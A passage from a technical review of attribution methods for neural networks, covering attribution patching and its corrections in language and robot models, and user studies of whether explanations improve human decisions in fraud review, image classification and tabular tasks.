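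Syed and colleagues also report that the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, and conclude that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two. The slope is weak evidence for this because noise flattens a fitted line, and with an R² of 0.27, a slope of 0.531 implies that the estimates and the true effects had almost the same spread. Better evidence comes from a set of outlier edges, for which Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from one value to the other and found that the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, as in the example that starts at z = 0.

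The hand-made circuits are an imperfect reference, as Syed and colleagues point out, and unstudied behaviours have no such circuits. They suggest using attribution patching to discard most edges and then ACDC to examine the rest. This combination did better on the Python task than attribution patching alone.

### Components that the gradient misses

A shortlist with a few useless components does little harm, because a researcher can patch each one and discard those with no effect. Leaving out a component that matters is a bigger problem. Kramár and colleagues looked for such omissions and found two main causes.

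One failure is the saturated attention in the example above. The fix recalculates the softmax exactly with the new query or key, and uses the gradient only from the attention weights onward. In the example, this replaces the estimated change in the attention weight, −0.02, with the true change, −0.88. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. A 10% error in estimating the indirect effect can make it −9.9, which reduces the estimated total to 0.1. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. When they block the layer that carries the indirect effect,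 the estimate is 10, so the component no longer looks negligible.

With both repairs, the method is called AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and counted the forward passes needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. Plain attribution patching did better than every alternative they tried, including one that patches random subsets of components, and AtP\* missed fewer of the important components. In one comparison on the 12-billion-parameter model, the softmax repair accounted for most of the improvement in the attention components. The repair for cancellation adds noticeable computation up front, and it helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

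Random subsets proved more useful for checking AtP\*'s results. The check excludes the components that AtP\* ranks highest, patches random groups of the rest, and compares the average effect of groups with and without each component. This comparison gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect that AtP\* could have missed. The check assumes that effects within a group roughly add up, but it needs far fewer runs than patching every component individually.

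### Replacing the gradient with relevance rules

Another fix is *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), which keeps the single backward pass but multiplies the change in activation by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead of by the gradient. It uses AttnLRP's rule for normalization layers and the usual LRP slope at activation functions.

The method was tested on 100 pairs of prompts for the name task. For four of the eight models tested, the table gives the gradient's correlation with activation patching, followed by that of the relevance rules.

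| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2, 7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

The gains are largest for MLP outputs in GPT-2, where the gradient was sometimes useless, and small for attention outputs in most models. Qwen2, the largest model at 7 billion parameters, has the weakest results under both methods, which is a reason for caution about larger models. All these figures come from one task with short, templated sentences.

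### Curvature in the rest of the network

In June 2026, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, asked where the error of the gradient formula comes from. With δ for the change in activation and H for the matrix of second derivatives of L, the next term of the Taylor expansion is

$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta+\text{remainder}$$

H describes how the whole downstream network responds to the component. The curvature of the component's own activation function is easier to calculate but is a poor substitute. Across three model families, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Corrections based on local curvature gave errors above 750%, far worse than making no correction.

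Zhang and Wang calculate the second-order term by differentiating the gradient once more, without building H. If the change is too large for one correction, they divide it into equal steps and correct each step. In the attention example, a single correction only moves the estimate from −0.02 to −0.10, because the second derivative is also tiny at z = 6. Five steps give −0.92, close to the true value of −0.88.

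The table shows the results for attention heads and other components. The error is averaged over the five components with the largest true effects and expressed as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the factual task, the model completes a statement of fact.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
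| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On GPT-2 and Llama, downstream curvature seems to explain most of the error on the name task. On Pythia, one correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. On the factual task, the correction removes only a small part of the error in every model.

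Integrated Gradients had the same problem on the factual task, with an error of 40.6% on the smaller Gemma model after ten steps per component. This is odd because, by completeness, integrating the gradient along the path from a to a′ gives the exact patching effect once the steps are fine enough. Either ten steps were far too few, or the estimates and the reference differ in some way unrelated to curvature.

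The correction is also hard to justify because it takes more computation than exact patching. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per component, or ten with five steps. An exact patch takes one forward pass, which needs less computation than a backward pass. Anyone who doubts a particular score can therefore patch that component instead. Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the components with a high "reliability score", the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate, but calculating that score already requires the second-order term.

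### A few exact measurements

Four months later, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) used the extra computation for exact patches instead. The method patches 256 neurons per layer. Some are a random sample drawn evenly from high and low estimates, and the rest are the neurons with the highest remaining estimates. The method then adds the median error in the random sample to the estimate of every neuron not yet patched. For example, if the sampled errors are −0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.05, every remaining estimate goes up by 0.03. TreeMSR similarly combines a formula with a sampled correction.

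The correction helps if most errors have the same sign, as they usually did on the prompts tested. On Gemma 2 9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, the error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same running time was used only to patch the neurons with the highest estimates. On Qwen3 32B it was 14% to 18% lower. The method was also more accurate than the second-order corrections at the settings Zhang and colleagues tried. But it offers little to a researcher who only wants the ten most important neurons, since both approaches found nearly all of them.

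The correction needs a random sample of neurons. When Zhang and colleagues used the errors of the highest-scoring neurons instead, the overall error on Gemma nearly doubled on two of the three tasks, because those neurons are not typical.

They also tried carrying corrections over from earlier prompts to later ones. This reduced the error of attribution patching by 75% to 79% for average effects on factual statements, but raised it by 52% on the name task with Qwen2.5 7B. They suspect the components they chose to measure were unrepresentative.

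### The same formula on two robot models

A study of robot control shows most clearly how much a new model can differ from the last one. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) examined two models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They altered the instructions in five ways, from replacing a word with a synonym to deleting the whole text, and patched the layers of the module that generates the movements.

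In GR00T, attribution patching closely matched activation patching, with a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero. The rank correlation was similar (0.097), so attribution patching would have been unreliable even for shortlisting components.

The worst failures came from reversing directions in the instructions, such as "left" and "right". In four layers of π0.5, attribution patching gave effects close to zero or slightly positive, while the true effects were clearly negative and, in some cases, over a hundred times as large. Even without these instructions, the correlation was only 0.097, although the agreement in rank rose to 0.251.

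Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects build up over the layers between the patch and the output, since the estimates for π0.5 were especially poor in the early layers. But GR00T also has many layers, and the two models differ in several ways, so the cause is unknown. A researcher should run exact patching on a few dozen components of every new model before trusting the formula.

### Learning the scores

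Even perfect patching measures each component alone, but a circuit is a group of components. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns a ranking of the components by training on groups of every size while keeping the model's weights fixed.

Each component's score starts at zero. At every training step, the program draws a random number k of components to keep. It adds one constant to all the scores, chosen so that their sigmoids sum to k, and uses these sigmoids as a mask. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, the masks are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for k = 2. A component with a mask of 0.71 gets 71% of its normal activation and 29% of its activation on the other prompt. The program runs the model with these mixed activations and adjusts the scores to favour the original answer.

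At the first step all scores are equal, so every component has the same mask, and the model is at a random point on the line between the two inputs. The first update is therefore, on average, a form of Integrated Gradients. Later updates depart from Integrated Gradients as the scores begin to differ.

Arora and colleagues tested Matryoshka Attribution on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which covers four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked components, replaces the activations of the rest with those from the other prompt, and measures how much of the logit difference remains. Its main score is the area under the curve that plots this measurement against the share of components kept, from 0.1% to 100%. In September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution led the official ranking with a score of 5.6, while the runner-up had 1.95. In the team's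 own comparison on the public test set, it significantly outperformed Integrated Gradients, AttnLRP, Expected Gradients and exact patching of single components.

A group that exactly preserved the model's behaviour at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the selected groups exaggerate the preference for the right answer several times, probably because they leave out components that normally reduce it. Training encourages this because it maximises the same logit difference. Arora and colleagues recognise the problem and add a measure that checks only whether the original answer still beats the alternative, with more weight on small groups. On that measure, their method scored higher than Integrated Gradients for some types of component and slightly lower for others.

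Exact patching gives the correct effect of each component on its own, but it still lost the comparison because these effects don't simply add up. More accurate estimates of single-component effects may not help in choosing a group of components.

Matryoshka Attribution produces one ranking for a whole task rather than explaining a single output. Arora and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to it, because its scores are not complete and it optimises the user's question directly. Their argument is reasonable, but the method requires the user to state the question as a training objective.

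### SHAP on learned features

Some researchers prefer units other than neurons, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few of its many thousands of features. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used an autoencoder with 32,768 features on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. They trained two small classifiers, one linear and one with a hidden layer, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features, and attributed the classifiers' outputs to the features. For the linear classifier, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave identical, exact attributions, as follows from the formula for linear models. They then changed individual features inside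 GPT-2 and measured how this affected the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

For the classifier with a hidden layer, the three methods agreed moderately to strongly with each other (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) but much less with the interventions. Across 116 features, the correlation between the size of the SHAP score and the size of the intervention's effect was 0.28. Signed scores did not predict the direction of the effect. For the linear classifier, the plain weights predicted direction better (0.41) than the exact Shapley values averaged over many reviews (−0.05).

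Xie and Al-Moubayed deliberately used SHAP scores to explain the classifiers and interventions to test the language model, so these results are not evidence that SHAP was inaccurate. This design shows how risky it is to treat an explanation of a classifier as an explanation of the underlying network, because GPT-2 may use a feature differently from the classifier or ignore it.

They also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a clause with clear sentiment, changed features got higher SHAP scores than unchanged ones in 79% of comparisons. When they deleted the sentiment word, the figure was 52%, barely above chance. Xie and Al-Moubayed think that deletion spreads small changes over many features. The baseline may explain the result more simply. Most features are inactive in most sentences, so a feature switched off by a deletion is close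 to its average value and gets a score near zero.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how components affect one another, which a ranked list of components does not. Its nodes are input tokens, internal components and output logits, and the weight of each edge measures how much one node contributed to another.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) builds such graphs from the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, using RelP's relevance rules for the backward pass. Each neuron's score is its activation times the modified gradient of the sum of the five highest logits, and the graph keeps neurons that account for more than 0.5% of that sum. As in CP-LRP, the backward pass skips queries and keys, so the graph can't explain where a head attends.

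*ADAG* mainly aims to automate the interpretation of the neurons, which earlier researchers had to do by hand. For every neuron, the program records which input tokens contributed to its activation and which output logits it raised or lowered. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, which keeps neurons with opposite effects apart. One language model then writes candidate descriptions of each group. Another model, or a separate call to the same one, tries to predict the group's attributions from each description alone, and the program keeps the description that led to the best predictions.

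The test case was a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Earlier studies had found that models first recall Texas and then Austin. The automatic groups included ones for Dallas, Texas, "capital" and "say Austin". The automatic descriptions predicted the input attributions about as well as human ones, with average correlations of 0.774 against 0.779. They did better on the output side, with 0.812 against 0.648. That comparison favours the automatic descriptions somewhat, because the program had chosen each one for its score on this test.

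A description with a good prediction score can still be wrong about the network, because it matches the attributions and so repeats any wrong score that the relevance rules give a neuron. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found close agreement with activation patching in small models but much weaker agreement in Qwen2 7B, and they did not test Llama. The individual steps of such a graph therefore still need to be checked by intervention, which is feasible once the graph has narrowed the candidates to a few groups.

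## Whether accurate attributions help people

An attribution error matters to readers only if it changes what they conclude or do. Baer, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) by making explanations wrong by known amounts.

### Explanations with a known error

Baer and colleagues showed 200 people curves made of 200 points each and asked them to predict which of two classes an AI would assign to each curve. The class depended on a peak or a valley 30 points wide, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heat map on each curve highlighted 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the region that decided the class, depending on the participant's group, and any remaining highlighting fell on the neighbouring part of the curve. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted 20 more without feedback. The researchers set the classes themselves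 instead of using a real AI, so they knew the correct explanation exactly.

| Correctness | People | Correct predictions | Difference from 100%, in points (95% interval) | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | – | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | −6.6 (−14.8 to 1.7) | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) | 2 |

Guessing would give 50%. The losses at 70% and 55% are clear, but the comparison between 85% and 100% is inconclusive, since its interval includes both no loss and a loss of almost 15 points. Baer and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness. However, the group at 70% was so close to guessing that its score had little room to fall further, so a steady decline to chance would produce much the same results.

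The experiment gives little reason to expect that small gains in numerical accuracy help someone who reads a heat map. Moving the map by 15% of its width is a large error compared with the differences between good estimators of Shapley values, yet groups of about 50 people were too small to show whether even this error mattered. Baer and colleagues also added random noise to 30% of the time points in the fully correct maps for realism. People could evidently learn from maps with many slightly wrong scores, as long as the right region stood out. But the experiment varied only the position of the map, so it did not directly measure the effect of numerical error.

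Even with fully correct maps, only 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the test curves, and many of the others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. People also judged their own understanding poorly. In the 70% group, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the fully correct group. The study had no group without an explanation, so it is unclear whether the inaccurate maps misled people or simply didn't help them.

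### Reviewing fraud and credit cases

In their April 2026 audit, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measured people's decisions rather than their ability to predict a model's output, which few jobs require. Reviewers judged whether cases from five datasets, including real card payments, were risky. They always saw the model's score, and usually also saw a bar chart of the four largest attributions with a short sentence about each. Every reviewer worked both with and without explanations. Only five of the 37 reviewers were professional fraud analysts. The models were logistic regressions and collections of decision trees, but the bar chart for a neural network would look the same.

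The audit found that explanations did not make decisions more accurate, but its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile benefit. It reports odds ratios, which are the odds of a correct decision with an explanation divided by the odds without one. These ranged from 0.76 for the marginal version to 1.19 for a version that draws each absent feature separately. The uncertainty range for the second estimate is about 0.8 to 1.7, and an odds ratio of 1.7 would raise a reviewer's accuracy from 70% to 80%.

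The rise in confidence is clearer. The odds of reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times as high with the conditional version as with no explanation. The ratio was 1.55 for a counterfactual version, which uses altered cases with a different model output as the baseline, and 1.49 for a baseline of feature means. The conditional and counterfactual versions, which had the largest increases in confidence, were also the least accurate in the audit. The fast method that produced their scores agreed with the reference calculation on the most important feature in only 63% of cases for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual version.

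The usual tests of faithfulness did not predict what reviewers thought of an explanation. The zero baseline had the best average result on the deletion test, but reviewers rated its explanations the least clear, with an odds ratio of 0.57 relative to the average. They rated the version with the best insertion result second least clear. When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared individual cases, none of the standard metrics was associated with higher clarity or confidence, and explanations concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence. These ratings measure reviewers' opinions, and accuracy differed too little between versions for the audit to properly test whether a better metric means better decisions.

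Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. More confidence without more accuracy is consistent with this bias, but the audit did not count how often reviewers followed a wrong score. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) comes closer to measuring this, although its explanations were texts written by a language model, not attributions. The texts made people rely more on the AI's predictions without making their decisions meaningfully more accurate. People who saw only the predictions followed them more often when they were right than when they were wrong. They were also more likely than people given persuasive explanations to exceed the AI's accuracy.

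### When the test resembles the job

An earlier series of fraud studies initially found a more favourable result, but it did not last. In 2021, Sérgio Jesus and colleagues asked three professional analysts to review transactions from an online shop and concluded that explanations significantly improved accuracy. However, half of the transactions were fraudulent, far more than in practice, the analysts could only approve or decline, and every mistake counted the same.

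In 2024, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the study with the same three analysts, new transactions and more realistic conditions (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*). About 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, and analysts could pass a doubtful one to a senior colleague. The main measure was regret, the revenue lost to wrong decisions as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have earned. Declining a legitimate $100 order counted as a loss of $80, and approving a fraudulent one counted as a loss of $300.

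The analysts reviewed 500 transactions in each of seven conditions. TreeSHAP computes Shapley values without sampling for tree-based models, and TreeInterpreter is another attribution method for them. Two placebo conditions highlighted random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

| Shown to the analysts | Regret | Seconds per case | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
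| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and model score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

None of the explanations significantly changed regret or accuracy compared with the model score alone. The apparent fall in the share of fraud caught isn't significant either, as each condition had only about 75 fraudulent transactions. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 16 and 14 seconds per case. These times include a 600-second penalty for each case passed to a senior colleague, which accounts for about 6 of TreeSHAP's 16 seconds. The analysts said they were sure of their decision over 10 percentage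 points more often with real explanations than with the score alone. The placebo explanations did not have this effect, so the analysts could tell something was wrong with them, but their decisions were no worse.

How much the model score helped depends on the measure. It raised accuracy by almost six points, mainly because analysts declined fewer legitimate orders. But regret barely changed, because analysts caught hardly any more fraud, and missing fraud is the more expensive mistake.

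All three analysts in this study went through the conditions in the same order, with TreeSHAP as the first explanation and the placebos last, so unfamiliarity may have caused part of the slowdown. Many things also changed between the two studies, so we can't tell which change removed the benefit.

Testing whether explanations help people requires a comparison group that gets the model's output without the explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues point to a 2018 trial in which five anaesthetists were better at anticipating low blood oxygen when they had a model with SHAP explanations than when they had no model at all. The predictions alone could have produced the whole improvement.

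### Learning how a classifier works

Attributions seem to help more when people have to learn a model's general rule. For *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from 240 to 242 of them for each of three tasks. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images, and did this three times. Some saw heat maps while studying, but nobody saw any during the tests, so those participants had to learn a rule from the maps.

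The first classifier used the background, such as snow, to distinguish huskies from wolves. The second distinguished two families of leaves that non-experts can't easily tell apart. The third confused kit foxes with red foxes about half the time in the images participants saw. The table gives accuracy relative to that of people who studied without maps, averaged over the three tests, so 1.20 means 20% more correct predictions. An asterisk marks a significant improvement.

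| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Uninformative map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The maps helped on the first two tasks but not on the third. In the last husky test, people who had studied SmoothGrad maps correctly predicted 78.0% of the answers, compared with 62.9% without maps. Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method because it alone gave a significant improvement on both of the first two tasks. Grad-CAM has a higher average over those tasks, so which method is better depends on whether consistency or the size of the improvement matters more. SmoothGrad is a sampling method because its noise is random,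 but it doesn't estimate Shapley values or Integrated Gradients, so its success isn't evidence that sampling is more accurate than a formula.

The uninformative map highlighted whatever would catch the eye in the image, regardless of the classifier. Colin and colleagues included it to check whether any map would help by making people pay more attention, and found that it didn't. They also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence for this is weak, since people did only 5% and 6% worse with the uninformative map than with no map on two tasks, and slightly better on the third.

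Faithfulness, measured with a deletion test, did not predict which maps helped people. If anything, the more faithful methods were less useful, although this pattern rests on only six methods and two tasks. Baer and colleagues describe two other image studies that also found no agreement between such metrics and how well people performed.

Colin and colleagues think the maps failed on foxes because a map shows which part of an image influences a classifier but not which property of that part matters. A bright patch on a fox's ear doesn't show whether the classifier responds to the ear's shape, size or colour. On the husky task, the location is nearly enough, because snow and grass are easy to tell apart. To test the idea, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Methods tended to be less useful when the regions were more alike, and on the fox task the regions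 were highly similar for every method. The explanation is plausible, but with only three tasks, other differences between the tasks could account for the result. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, followed up with a method that extracts recurring visual patterns from a network and scores the importance of each pattern instead of each pixel.

People also did better with attributions in an experiment on tabular data. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 335 people to predict a model's answers about wine quality, income or forest type from five features. Some saw signed attributions from SHAP or LIME, some saw only the positive scores, and a control group saw no explanation. People with signed attributions predicted the model's answers significantly better than the control group. Those who had practised with either kind of explanation also did better after it was taken away,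 though which comparisons were significant varied between datasets.

In a preliminary study with 20 students, everyone who saw signed attributions roughly added up the bars. This works with SHAP because of completeness, so people can get the answer without knowing anything about wine or the model. After the bars were removed, only 32% to 65% of the sessions still fitted this strategy, with people recalling or guessing the bars. In the other sessions, people went back to watching a few features. Baer and colleagues' heat maps had no signed values to add up, which may be one reason why so many of their participants learned nothing.

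The result also depends on who took part. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 165 people who failed questions about how to read the display. A bank or hospital usually can't exclude staff or customers for that reason.

### How much an explanation could add

A study that finds no benefit leaves open whether people used the explanation badly or whether it had nothing to offer them. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, separate these possibilities with decision theory. They begin with an ideal decision-maker who knows how all the available information relates to the truth and always chooses the action with the best expected payoff. With information V, this decision-maker earns on average

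$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

where u(a, s) is the payoff of action a when the truth is s. Now let D be the decisions that people make without the explanation Z. The most the explanation itself could add to what they already use is

$$R_{D\cup Z}-R_D$$

If this is zero, the explanation carries no further information about the right decision.

In one example, a doctor must decide whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy that finds the disease is worth 1, a needless one 0, and no biopsy 0.5, so a biopsy is worthwhile if the risk is above 50%. The patients have had two blood tests, a and b. Half test negative on both and have a 20% risk. A quarter are positive only on a and a quarter only on b, and both groups have an 80% risk. A model gives the correct risk, 0.2 + 0.6a + 0.6b. With a zero baseline, the exact Shapley value is 0.6 for a positive test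 and 0 for a negative one.

Without any information, the risk is 50% and the doctor's average payoff is 0.5. With the model's score, the doctor biopsies the high-risk half, which raises the average payoff to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. The exact attribution also tells the doctor which test was positive, which the score doesn't. This information has no value for this decision, because the risk is 80% whichever test was positive, so the doctor makes the same choice and the average payoff stays at 0.65.

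The attribution gains value if the doctor knows something the model doesn't. Suppose the machine for test b is faulty, and patients who are positive only on b have a 20% risk. Patients with a high score now have an average risk of 50%, so the score alone is worthless and the doctor earns 0.5. With the attribution, the doctor can biopsy only patients whose high score comes from a, and earns 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.575. A rough attribution of 0.5 to one test and 0.1 to the other would be as useful as the correct 0.6 and 0, because it points to the same test.

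The doctor in this example sees only the score. A doctor who also sees the test results doesn't need the attribution. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that an explanation calculated from the inputs and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. But a real reviewer with 200 fields on the screen may overlook the one that matters, and an attribution can draw attention to it. In that case the attribution helps by making information easier to use, and only an experiment with people can measure that benefit.

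Guo and colleagues applied their method to two earlier experiments. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and were not very good at it without help. LIME heat maps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13). Heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10), so much of the gain may not have depended on which words the map highlighted. In the second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added almost no useful information to what people's own decisions already reflected, and their measured effects were between −2 and 1 points. Researchers could have predicted this from a pilot study without explanations.

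Their calculation requires labelled cases and a payoff for every outcome. For images and text, it also requires grouping similar inputs, so the results depend on how the inputs are grouped.

### Deciding what an attribution is for

In the biopsy example, judging how useful an attribution is requires specifying a decision and a payoff. Research papers often leave these out. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 papers on explaining models from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its classifications, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve and 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers and agreed with 88% of them.

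Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field should define what explanations are for before it develops more methods. In their view, a paper should state who will use the explanation and for what, and a metric such as faithfulness should count only after someone has shown that it predicts success at that task. One objection is that deep learning advanced through trial and error long before there was any theory. They reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions measurably improved, and that explanation research has none.

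Practitioners are more positive. Of 34 researchers and practitioners in the same paper's survey, 44% said explanations had helped them significantly and another 32% said moderately. But 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer. Some of their uses, such as debugging a model or understanding data, also differ from the case-by-case decisions in the fraud studies. Attributions did help in the husky experiment, which is closer to debugging.

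Accuracy may still matter despite these disappointing results. Baer and colleagues cite experiments in which plainly wrong explanations did harm. In one, people identified birds less accurately when the AI's explanations were wrong, and non-experts were affected most. In another, on architectural styles, wrong explanations also made people worse at the task when they later worked alone. The errors in these explanations were much larger than the difference between a good estimate of a Shapley value and an exact one.

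### Attributions that nobody reads

In some uses, no person reads the attributions, so clarity and confidence don't matter, but speed can determine whether the use is possible. Training is the best tested of these uses. The experiments with bias-free networks showed that a penalty on attributions can improve a model trained on little data, and a one-pass formula makes that penalty practical to compute. Fel describes a related method that trains image classifiers to imitate human explanations as well as give the right answers, and the classifiers became more accurate. In both cases, researchers can measure the benefit in the trained model without asking anyone whether an explanation was helpful.

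Attribution patching has also worked in some tests as a screening step, where it shortlisted components of a language model for exact patching. An error that shifts every score equally does no harm here, because only the ranking matters.

The evidence is thinnest for monitoring, in which a program would check attributions for signs that a model relies on the wrong things. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues point out that payment systems need explanations within milliseconds, but a person still reads them. The closest thing to a test of automated monitoring is an experiment by Guo and colleagues. They asked a language model, Qwen3-14B, to judge whether another model's training data had included toxic comments, and showed it the most important features from a sparse autoencoder. Showing it one or two features made no measurable difference to its accuracy, and showing it five raised its accuracy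 by 4 percentage points. They intended the language model as a stand-in for a human auditor, and did not vary the accuracy of the attributions.
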